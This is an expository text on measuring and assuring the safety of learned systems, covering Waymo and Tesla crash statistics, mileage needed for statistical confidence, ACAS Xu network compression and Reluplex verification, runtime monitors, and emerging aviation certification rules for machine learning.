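Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police, but it doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. This probably understates its advantage on those measures. On the other hand, Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. That cannot explain the reduction in airbag deployments, because the airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

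The average driver is also a fairly low standard, since some drivers are drunk, tired or in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Compared with drivers of recent car models, Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. There is still no comparison with the crash rates of sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

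Waymo chose the methods for its own comparison, but outsiders can check much of it. The crash reports are federal records, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted. US law does not require companies to report mileage, and Waymo's competitors do not publish theirs, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers all the companies that file crash reports by comparing only the mix of crash types, so it does not measure how often their cars crash.

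### Tesla's crash record

For FSD, the most detailed comparison covers North America from January to October 2025. Tesla counts a "major collision" when an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, fires. It compares cars using FSD with Teslas that people drove themselves, with features such as automatic emergency braking:

| Type of road | FSD miles | Major collisions with FSD | Rate per million miles, FSD | Rate, driven manually | Reduction (95% interval) |
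|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 1,206 million | 142 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% (34% to 54%) |
| Main roads | 201 million | 29 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% (55% to 78%) |
| Busy town roads | 423 million | 162 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% (41% to 57%) |
| Local streets | 82 million | 49 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% (21% to 55%) |

Collision rates need to be compared separately for each type of road, because highways have the fewest major collisions per mile and made up 63% of FSD miles but only 46% of manual miles. Across all roads, FSD's major-collision rate was 61% lower than the manual rate. With the same mix of roads as manual driving, and its rate on each type of road unchanged, FSD's overall rate would be about 48% lower than the manual rate.

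The same problem may remain within each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers turn FSD off in heavy rain or before a difficult junction, those harder miles count as manual driving. Tesla does attribute a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the preceding five seconds, so a last-moment handover does not make it a manual-driving collision. The narrow intervals in the table account only for chance, not for any of these differences.

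Tesla's public claims use a weaker comparison. In 2026, its safety page reported one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Electrek, an eightfold difference. Manually driven Teslas in the 2025 data went about 2 million miles between major collisions, three times the figure for the average driver, so much of the difference has nothing to do with FSD. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out that the average US car is more than 12 years old. Tesla also had to estimate the US average from federal samples of crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a different criterion from a restraint firing.

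Outsiders cannot easily check these figures, although Tesla reports that the Dutch vehicle authority helped audit the 2025 data. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal crash records with key details blacked out. The crash counts from those records are rising. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes with Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. But the fleet's daily FSD mileage doubled between January and late April, so the rise does not by itself show that the system has become more dangerous.

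Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates are not directly comparable, because the roads and definitions differ and the Tesla figure describes software and a driver working together. Airbags in Waymo's own cars deployed 0.05 times per million miles, while Teslas using FSD had 0.38 major collisions per million miles on busy town roads. The data cannot show how FSD would perform alone on Waymo's streets.

### How many miles are enough

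Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes far more driving to measure them. Suppose fatal events occur at random at an average rate of λ per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is

e^(−λn).

As with the error bounds for language models, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

The bound of 0.3% after 1,000 test cases without an error comes from the same rule.

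Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organization RAND, applied this to the US death rate, then about one per 92 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars need about

3 × 92 million ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. If one death occurs, the bound becomes 4.74/n and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

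Estimating the fatality rate takes even more miles. With k deaths, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√k of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths. At the fatality rate of human drivers, that many deaths would occur in 8.8 billion miles. Aviation requires much lower failure rates, and no fleet could collect enough evidence for them this way.

Waymo averaged about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026, so it must have passed 275 million miles in July, a total that seemed out of reach in 2016. It has not met Kalra and Paddock's condition of driving that far without a death, because its record includes one. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the death still counts because death rates for human drivers also include crashes that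 the driver did not cause. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes rural roads and freeways and changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, the required distance would be 224 million miles instead of 275 million.

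Tesla's fleet passed 10 billion miles with FSD in 2026. That is enough to estimate a death rate to within 20%, but the rate would describe supervised driving. Tesla's European results also describe supervised driving. EVWire (2026) reports that Teslas using FSD had no highway collisions in 26.0 million miles between April and July 2026, while manually driven Teslas had 88 in 266.8 million. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.12 collisions per million miles for FSD, compared with a rate of 0.33 for manual driving. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but drivers may have chosen easier trips for FSD or prevented collisions by taking over.

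### New software and new cities

The 3/n rule assumes that all n miles come from the same system under the same conditions, but developers keep changing both. If a company replaces its software after 100 million miles, those miles support a claim about the new version only if it is at least as safe as the old one.

In Tesla's data, FSD's rate of major collisions on busy town roads fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, so the 2024 figure no longer described the system people were using. The rate on highways rose by 17%, although this could easily be due to chance. An update can make a car safer in one setting and more dangerous in another, and a combined average may hide the difference.

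Restarting the count with each version would leave too little evidence. If Waymo released new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles before the next was due. Even without a serious crash in those miles, the upper bound on the version's crash rate would be 0.18 per million miles, only slightly below the human rate of 0.21. Waymo therefore pools the crash records of all its versions and relies on other evidence to approve a new one, including simulations, tests and an assurance case. The pooled record is a check on that approval process, and it gives some reason to trust the next release, provided that the process is equally good at judging what is new in it.

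The same difficulty arises in a new city such as Atlanta, where Waymo's record on serious crashes does not by itself show that its cars are safer than average drivers. The cars had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles there, which Waymo's table lists as a 100% reduction. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, average drivers would have had about two over that distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by luck. The upper bound on Waymo's rate is 3/8.6, or 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate.

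Results from other cities make it more plausible, because many hazards are the same everywhere. Insurers handle such problems with *credibility weighting*, which averages the local record with experience elsewhere and gives the local record more weight as it grows. But the method depends on assuming how similar the places are. Waymo's comparison covers neither freeways nor cities with much snow, so there is little relevant experience for those conditions.

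### When many cars need help at once

In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic signals in San Francisco. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes Waymo cars that stopped in the streets with their hazard lights on. The company's remote staff appear to have been overwhelmed, and Waymo suspended its service for the day.

Carchidi presents the incident as an example of learned systems failing in unfamiliar conditions, but the cars did have a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo said afterward that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but had sometimes requested human confirmation that it was safe to go. These requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars that had stopped as a precaution blocked traffic.

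A driverless car that asks for help is abstaining, like a language model that declines to answer, and this works only if someone is free to respond. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, at different times, and each request takes one minute to handle. On average, 17 cars need help at any moment, and a staff of 30 is enough about 99.9% of the time. If a power cut makes all 1,000 cars ask at once, the same staff needs 33 minutes to answer each car once, and a car may have to ask again at the next junction.

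The calculation for an ordinary day assumes that cars get into difficulty independently. A power cut, an earthquake or a failure of the mobile network affects them all at once. A company can plan for this by hiring more staff, letting the cars proceed by themselves in more situations, or taking them off the road when requests start to build up. Letting them proceed raises coverage but removes a check when the streets are most confusing.

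Crash statistics are of little use for measuring the risk from robotaxis that stop in the road. Waymo's record includes collisions with a stopped robotaxi, but not the delay to an ambulance behind it. Hundreds of millions of miles may also include only a few city-wide power cuts, which is a small sample for estimating how the fleet behaves in one.

Remote staff can make mistakes as well. Waymo's remote staff advise the car, which continues to drive itself. Tesla began removing safety monitors from its robotaxis in January 2026, and its remote staff can steer the cars. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, a remote operator was driving in five of the robotaxis' 43 reported crashes. In four of those five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself, so the operator was taking over a situation that the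 software had already failed to handle.

### Drivers who stop paying attention

A robotaxi that stops and calls for help has detected a problem, whereas a supervised system may drive through a red light without warning the driver, who then has to notice the mistake. In October 2025, US regulators opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas over possible failures to obey traffic signals and stop signs, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*.

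Remote staff can take a minute to respond to a stopped robotaxi, but the driver of a moving car has very little time. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 27 meters every second, so a driver who looks up after three seconds has already covered about 80 meters.

Let m be the number of dangerous mistakes the system makes per million miles, and q the share that the driver catches. The crash rate from these mistakes is

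m·(1 − q).

Suppose a supervised self-driving system makes 1,000 mistakes per million miles that would each cause a crash unless the driver intervened. If the driver catches 99.9% of them, there is one crash per million miles. Now suppose an update cuts the mistakes to 100. A driver who sees a mistake only once every 10,000 miles may start to look at a phone. If the driver catches only 99% of the mistakes, there is still one crash per million miles, and at 95% there are five. Better software can therefore make supervised driving more dangerous if drivers become less attentive.

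IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising leads to fatigue, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. Marketing can encourage excessive trust. A letter from Senator Markey's office cites a California judge's December 2025 ruling that Tesla had deceptively marketed Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system.

Tesla disputes that FSD makes drivers less alert. A camera watches the driver, and if the driver does not respond to increasingly urgent warnings, the car slows to a stop. On highways in 2025, the cameras detected 67% fewer signs of fatigue per mile with FSD than in manual driving (95% interval 64% to 69%), or 0.44 per 1,000 miles compared with 1.34. In a European test, about 92% of drivers using FSD checked a mirror, window or screen before changing lanes, compared with 81% to 91% of those driving manually.

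These results are evidence against the simplest worry, that drivers using FSD fall asleep or stop looking around. But the European drivers were trained testers in engineering cars, and a person can be awake while thinking about something else. A glance at a mirror does not show whether the driver would react in time if the car made a mistake. To estimate q, Tesla would need to know how many dangerous mistakes FSD makes and how many of them drivers correct. The collision rates reflect only the mistakes that drivers failed to correct and crashes that nobody could have avoided.

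Investigations of individual crashes can establish whether a driver was watching the road, but not how often other drivers look away without crashing. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that federal regulators have opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which they suspected driver assistance was on. One concerns a Model 3 that hit a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a 76-year-old woman.

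## Aircraft collision avoidance and the certification of learned components

Because pilots may not notice each other in time to avoid a collision, all large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid them (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, *Reluplex*, 2017). Engineers have designed a family of successors, ACAS X. The version for drones, ACAS Xu, can also advise a left or right turn. It looks up its advice in a very large table, which researchers have compressed into small neural networks.

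Those networks are unusually well suited to proof because each piece of advice depends on only seven numbers and can be compared with the right answer in the table. No such table exists for reading chest X-rays or driving on city streets.

### Advice computed in advance

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the part of ACAS Xu that handles turns. It has five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Its seven inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory.

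Engineers calculate a score for every advisory in every situation by working backward in time, a method called *dynamic programming*. They assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to alerts. If they already have the scores for the next moment, the score of advisory a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·max Q(s′, a′).

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, which is negative for a penalty. The maximum is the score of the best advisory a′ in a possible next situation s′, and the sum weights these scores by the probability P of each situation. A turn that incurs a small penalty now can still score highest because it makes a later collision less likely.

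In flight, the computer finds the stored situation nearest to the real one and issues the advisory with the highest score. If the sensor data leave the situation uncertain, it averages the scores over several possible situations, weighting each by its likelihood. The scores depend on a model of how aircraft move, so the table can give bad advice if that model is wrong.

The original table is hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, mostly where neighboring scores vary smoothly. That left 120 million situations with five scores each, or 600 million numbers, which still need more than 2 GB. Aircraft computers are often old designs because certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues estimate that the table would have to shrink below 120 MB to fit on them.

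### What compression changes

Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network has about 600,000 parameters and takes up 2.4 MB, a thousandth of the table's size.

A small error in a score can change the advice when two advisories score almost the same. The researchers therefore made training penalize an error more if it lowered the score of the table's best advisory or raised the score of another. With this change, the network kept 90% to 94% of the table's turning advisories, compared with 72% to 74% under ordinary training.

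The network's advice differed from the table's in 2.02% of the stored situations, or about 2.4 million. This figure gives equal weight to situations that arise every day and ones that may never arise. It also counts all disagreements equally, whether the network advised a gentle left turn instead of a sharp one or "clear of conflict" instead of a turn.

Where the network differs from the table, it is sometimes better. Because the computer rounds each situation to the nearest stored one, the table's advice changes in jumps, while the network's scores vary smoothly. In one simulated encounter, the network raised the alarm seven seconds before the table did and avoided a near-collision.

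The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so the researchers replaced it with 45 small ones, each for a different combination of previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation. They then simulated 10 million encounters:

| Source of advice | Near-collisions per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
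| Table | 1.47 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| First 45 networks | 1.85 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| Final 45 networks | 1.45 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first set of small networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. Part of the cause was a penalty in the table that starts abruptly at a certain separation between the flight paths. The networks compute continuous functions, so they blurred the jump and got nearby scores wrong as well. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code add it back afterward. They also retrained the networks to allow for adjustments that ACAS Xu makes to the scores in flight.

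The final networks had about 21 fewer near-collisions than the table in 10 million simulated encounters, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results support the claim that the networks are about as safe as the table on average in similar encounters.

### What Reluplex proved

No matter how many encounters researchers simulate, some inputs between them remain untested. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to check every input in a chosen region at once.

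The ACAS Xu networks consist of units called *ReLUs*. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it is not (the unit is "off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a linear formula, and a standard algorithm called simplex can determine whether any input in a given region breaks a given rule. But each network has 300 units, so there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

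Reluplex avoids trying every combination of "on" and "off" units. It treats a unit's input and output as separate variables that may be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one by one. It considers a unit's "on" and "off" cases separately only after that unit has needed repair five times. It also calculates the range of values each unit can take, much as Astrée does for the variables in a program, and these ranges often show that a unit is always on or always off. After Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units into cases, the ranges often determined whether each of the others was on or off.

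The search ends with an input that breaks the rule or with a proof that no such input exists, unless time runs out. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Violated | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
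| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first region) | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| The same (second region) | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties, each of a single network | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

In all, Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 combinations of property and network. The 35 violations in the second row occurred because the networks strongly favor repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may score "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away. The researchers judged this behavior acceptable and the property too strict.

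The violation in the last row was a real fault. One network gave advice inconsistent with the table when the aircraft were far apart in height and the previous advisory had been a gentle left turn. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

The proofs in the first row took about 110 hours of computing time. Newer tools can check most such properties of these networks in minutes, so time is no longer the main obstacle for networks of this size.

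Even a complete set of proofs would not have shown that the drone avoids collisions. Each property concerns a single advisory, whereas a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft respond. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that searched for regions where following an ACAS X table cannot lead to a collision. The ten properties also leave large parts of the input space unexamined, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give dangerous advice elsewhere.

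Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers to save time, which can introduce errors into its results. It regularly measures the accumulated rounding error and restores its equations if the error grows too large. The researchers say that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee them. A proof checker like the one used for translated programs would give stronger assurance, and the researchers list checkable proofs as future work.

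### Keeping the table where the proof fails

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a system that uses a network wherever engineers have verified it against the table, and keeps table entries only for the remaining cases.

To build such a system, engineers can divide the input space into small boxes, each covering a range of distances, directions, headings and speeds. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network gives only advice that the table also gives in or next to that box. If the verifier succeeds, the engineers delete the table entries for that box. If it finds a counterexample or runs out of time, they keep them. In flight, the computer finds the box that contains the current situation and uses the table if that box's entries were kept, or the network if they were deleted.

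The network's coverage is then the proved share of the input space. Call it v. If the networks take up N megabytes and the full table T, the system needs

N + (1 − v)·T.

With 3 MB of networks and a 2,400 MB table, the results would be:

| Proved share of the table | Memory needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 243 MB |
| 95% | 123 MB |
| 99% | 27 MB |

To keep memory use below 120 MB, engineers would have to prove the networks correct on slightly more than 95% of the table. This calculation excludes the memory needed to record which boxes have passed.

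The system resembles a language model that abstains below a confidence threshold, except that a proof, rather than the network's confidence, determines which cases the network handles. Wrong answers are therefore excluded even when the network assigns them high confidence. The table handles the remaining cases, and its answers are correct by definition because the table is the specification. If the verifier and the aircraft's computer work correctly, the combined system covers every situation with no errors relative to the table.

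Proofs are hardest near the borders between advisories. If the table switches from left to right inside a box, the network will probably switch at a slightly different point. Smaller boxes confine the disagreement to less of the space, but halving the width of every box in all five dimensions produces 32 times as many boxes. With 20 intervals per dimension, 45 networks have 144 million boxes in total. At one second per proof, 1,000 processors would take about 40 hours to check them. After one halving, they would take about 53 days.

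Accepting any advice that the table gives nearby makes more boxes pass but weakens the guarantee. In a head-on encounter, for example, turning left and turning right may both be safe, but alternating between them is not, and a check that considers one moment at a time cannot rule out such alternation.

The proved share is also measured over the table rather than over flying time. Most of the time any intruder is far away and the advice is then easy to verify, so the network might handle far more than 95% of an ordinary flight. The table would matter most in close encounters, where advice changes over short distances.

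### Monitors that enforce a limit

Most learned components have no table to fall back on, but engineers can pair each one with a *runtime monitor*, a simpler program that takes over before the component can do harm. The braking computer on a driverless train and the label checks around AI agents are both examples. A monitor only has to recognize when an action would break a stated limit, so it can be simple enough to verify.

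A monitor has to act while there is still a safe way out. Suppose a learned program steers a drone along efficient routes, and a monitor that checks the distance to other aircraft once a second can order an evasive turn. If the aircraft approach each other at speed v, the turn takes t seconds to work and they must stay at least d apart, the monitor has to step in when the distance falls to

d + v·(t + 1).

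If two aircraft close at 300 meters per second, the avoiding turn takes 20 seconds, and they must stay at least 150 meters apart, the monitor must detect the other aircraft when it is more than 6 kilometers away. A monitor with a sensor range of 4 kilometers would act too late, even if its code had been proved correct.

The limit also determines how much of the task the learned program handles. A monitor designed for higher closing speeds is more cautious and will take over more often, including in encounters the program would have handled safely. These false alarms lower the program's coverage.

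The monitor in this example needs to know only distances and speeds. If the other aircraft broadcasts its position, a radio receiver can supply them. A glider or a flock of birds may not broadcast its position, so the drone may need a camera and a learned model that recognizes objects. The monitor would then depend on a learned model, even though its purpose is to guard against errors by learned components.

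Perception is hard to monitor partly because a missed aircraft produces no output to check. When a model outputs a detection, a simple program can check whether the object is a plausible size and moves as an aircraft could. To catch a miss, the monitor has to detect the aircraft on its own, which is as hard to specify as finding a pedestrian.

Some monitors instead detect images unlike those in the training data. These *out-of-distribution* detectors can warn that a model is outside its operating domain, but they are usually also statistical. They may accept a familiar-looking image that the model processes incorrectly, or reject an unusual one that it would have processed correctly.

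*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends reducing the trust placed in any one perception model. A developer can use different kinds of sensors, arrange several layers of defense and restrict each model to a very small operating domain. A radar, for example, may detect an aircraft that a camera loses in the sun's glare. A second sensor adds less protection the more often both fail at once.

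### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

Regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner to occur less often than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, testers would need three billion hours without such a failure to show this with 95% confidence. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to accumulate those hours.

Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered a possible shortcut. Suppose three teams write the same program independently and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail in the same hour at a rate of about

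3 × (10⁻⁵)² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰,

which meets the target. Testing each version for a few hundred thousand hours is feasible.

Versions written by different programmers may not fail independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. If even 1% of one version's failures are shared with another, the rate of joint failures is about 10⁻⁷, which is a hundred times too high. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would take about as many hours of testing as the testers had hoped to save.

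The same objection applies to a learned component and its monitor. If the component makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one mistake in a million, the combination fails once in a billion hours, but only if that miss rate holds in the situations where the component fails. If both rely on cameras, the monitor may miss half of the mistakes the component makes in fog. Unlike testing, a proof can establish that the monitor reacts to every dangerous input it receives, so that only the sensors and hardware need a measured failure rate.

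Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by another route. Suppose testers start with no opinion about a system's failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible, and then observe t hours without a failure. The probability of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s).

If a system runs for a year without failing, the chance that it will run a second year without failing is only one half. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of one in the next hour is about one in 10,000. Anyone who claims a chance of one in a billion after that much testing must be relying on something besides the tests.

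Besides testing, the evidence for conventional aircraft software comes from understanding how the program works. Engineers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, review the design and sometimes prove properties of it. This evidence does not yield a numerical measure of reliability, and critics can fairly question how much reliability it adds, but it addresses inputs that nobody tested. Engineers can inspect much less of a trained network in this way, because nobody wrote its parameters to meet a particular requirement.

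### How much trust to place in the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers cannot currently understand learned components well enough to show that they are free of dangerous faults. They therefore recommend assuming that a learned component will fail, much as engineers have done with purchased software of uncertain quality, and basing the safety argument on guards, the surrounding components that catch its failures. A guard may use some machine learning itself if a simpler guard monitors it, but the last guard should be conventional software with strong evidence behind it.

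They contrast this *dependability* perspective with a *trustworthiness* perspective, which relies on training, testing and examining the learned component itself. They accept that most systems will need some of both, since many guards depend on learned perception. The two perspectives differ on how much weight evidence about the model should carry in an assurance case.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, give it more credit. They estimate the probability that a classifier will get a random input wrong in actual use. Their method divides the input space into small cells and combines two quantities for each: the probability pᵢ that an input in use will fall in cell i, and the share eᵢ of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong. The overall estimate is

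Σ pᵢ·eᵢ.

The probabilities pᵢ make up the *operational profile*, a description of how people will use the system. To simplify, suppose a camera model for spotting aircraft has only three cells:

| Conditions | Share of use | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 90% | 0.001% | 0.0009% |
| Haze | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Low sun | 1% | 2% | 0.02% |

The total is about 0.03%, and two-thirds of it comes from the 1% of flying done in low sun. If low sun made up 5% of flying and clear sky 86%, the total would be 0.11%. Unlike a single average over test images, this calculation shows which conditions to train for or exclude from the operating domain.

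Dong and colleagues criticize tests that check only whether any input near a given one causes an error. Such a test gives the same result whether one input in the region causes an error or a tenth of them do. They argue that every practical application tolerates some risk, so developers need to know what proportion of inputs cause errors. Their argument is reasonable when errors arise by accident, but the yes-or-no answer from Reluplex is more relevant against an attacker.

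The full version of the method requires cells small enough that all inputs in one have the same correct answer. Dividing five inputs into 20 intervals each gives 3.2 million cells. A picture has thousands of pixels, which produces far too many cells to list, so developers have to estimate from samples. Another limit is that the profile pᵢ is a forecast of future use. Dong and colleagues tried the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, and they propose updating the method's estimates during operation.

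An error rate weighted by the operational profile describes the intended use better than one from a standard test set, but it is still an average. According to the National Academies report, safety engineers concentrate on the rare cases that cause harm.

The approaches suit different parts of the same aircraft. Engineers can prove properties of a small network that turns seven numbers into advice, and they can verify a monitor that enforces a minimum distance. For a camera model, they rely mostly on measured error rates, which limit the safety of the whole system. If the camera misses one aircraft in 1,000 and no other sensor detects it, even perfect advice from the table will not prevent a collision with that aircraft.

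### The rules for aircraft

Conventional certification is poorly suited to neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that standards require developers to trace requirements to code and to show that their tests have exercised that code. In a neural network, almost every input exercises every unit to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

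The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI on November 10, 2025. They cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance on more advanced automation, which a person may supervise remotely or not at all.

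The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, are jointly writing the technical standard that developers would follow, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's August presentation, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. Supporting material, including worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning, is due in June 2027.

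In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) said it expects developers to state the boundaries of the operating domain and what the system must not be used for, and to include abnormal conditions and rare combinations in their tests. For ACAS Xu, the domain can be a list of permitted ranges for seven numbers. A camera system needs a description of weather, light and backgrounds precise enough to determine whether a given flight is within the domain.

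The operating domain also determines what data the developer needs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), which works through a collision-avoidance example, explains that the domain must guide how developers select, collect and prepare data. If the domain includes haze, the training and test data must include enough of it. Developers also have to show how they chose and labeled the data. Under EASA's earlier guidance, which Bezzecchi and colleagues summarize, they must test on independent data and put a numerical bound on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs.

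After approval, the operator has to watch for declining performance, changes in the incoming data, security threats and unexpected behavior. EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether that person can realistically perform their role when something goes wrong. It would relax the requirements for AI tools whose output someone verifies fully and independently. Checking generated code with a compiler or a proof checker follows the same principle.

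The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started from individual applications instead of general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such application, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins documented the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show that the network complies with existing rules. The FAA is also concerned that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model. It wants measurements of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

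Aviation standards grade components from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, down to level D, where it would be a minor problem. Collins chose a level D function, the altitude adviser. The first edition of the joint standard will cover only levels C and D. EASA will initially accept learned components only at those levels, and only if they are trained before use on labeled examples. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, so a learned component whose failure could by itself cause a crash has no established route to approval.
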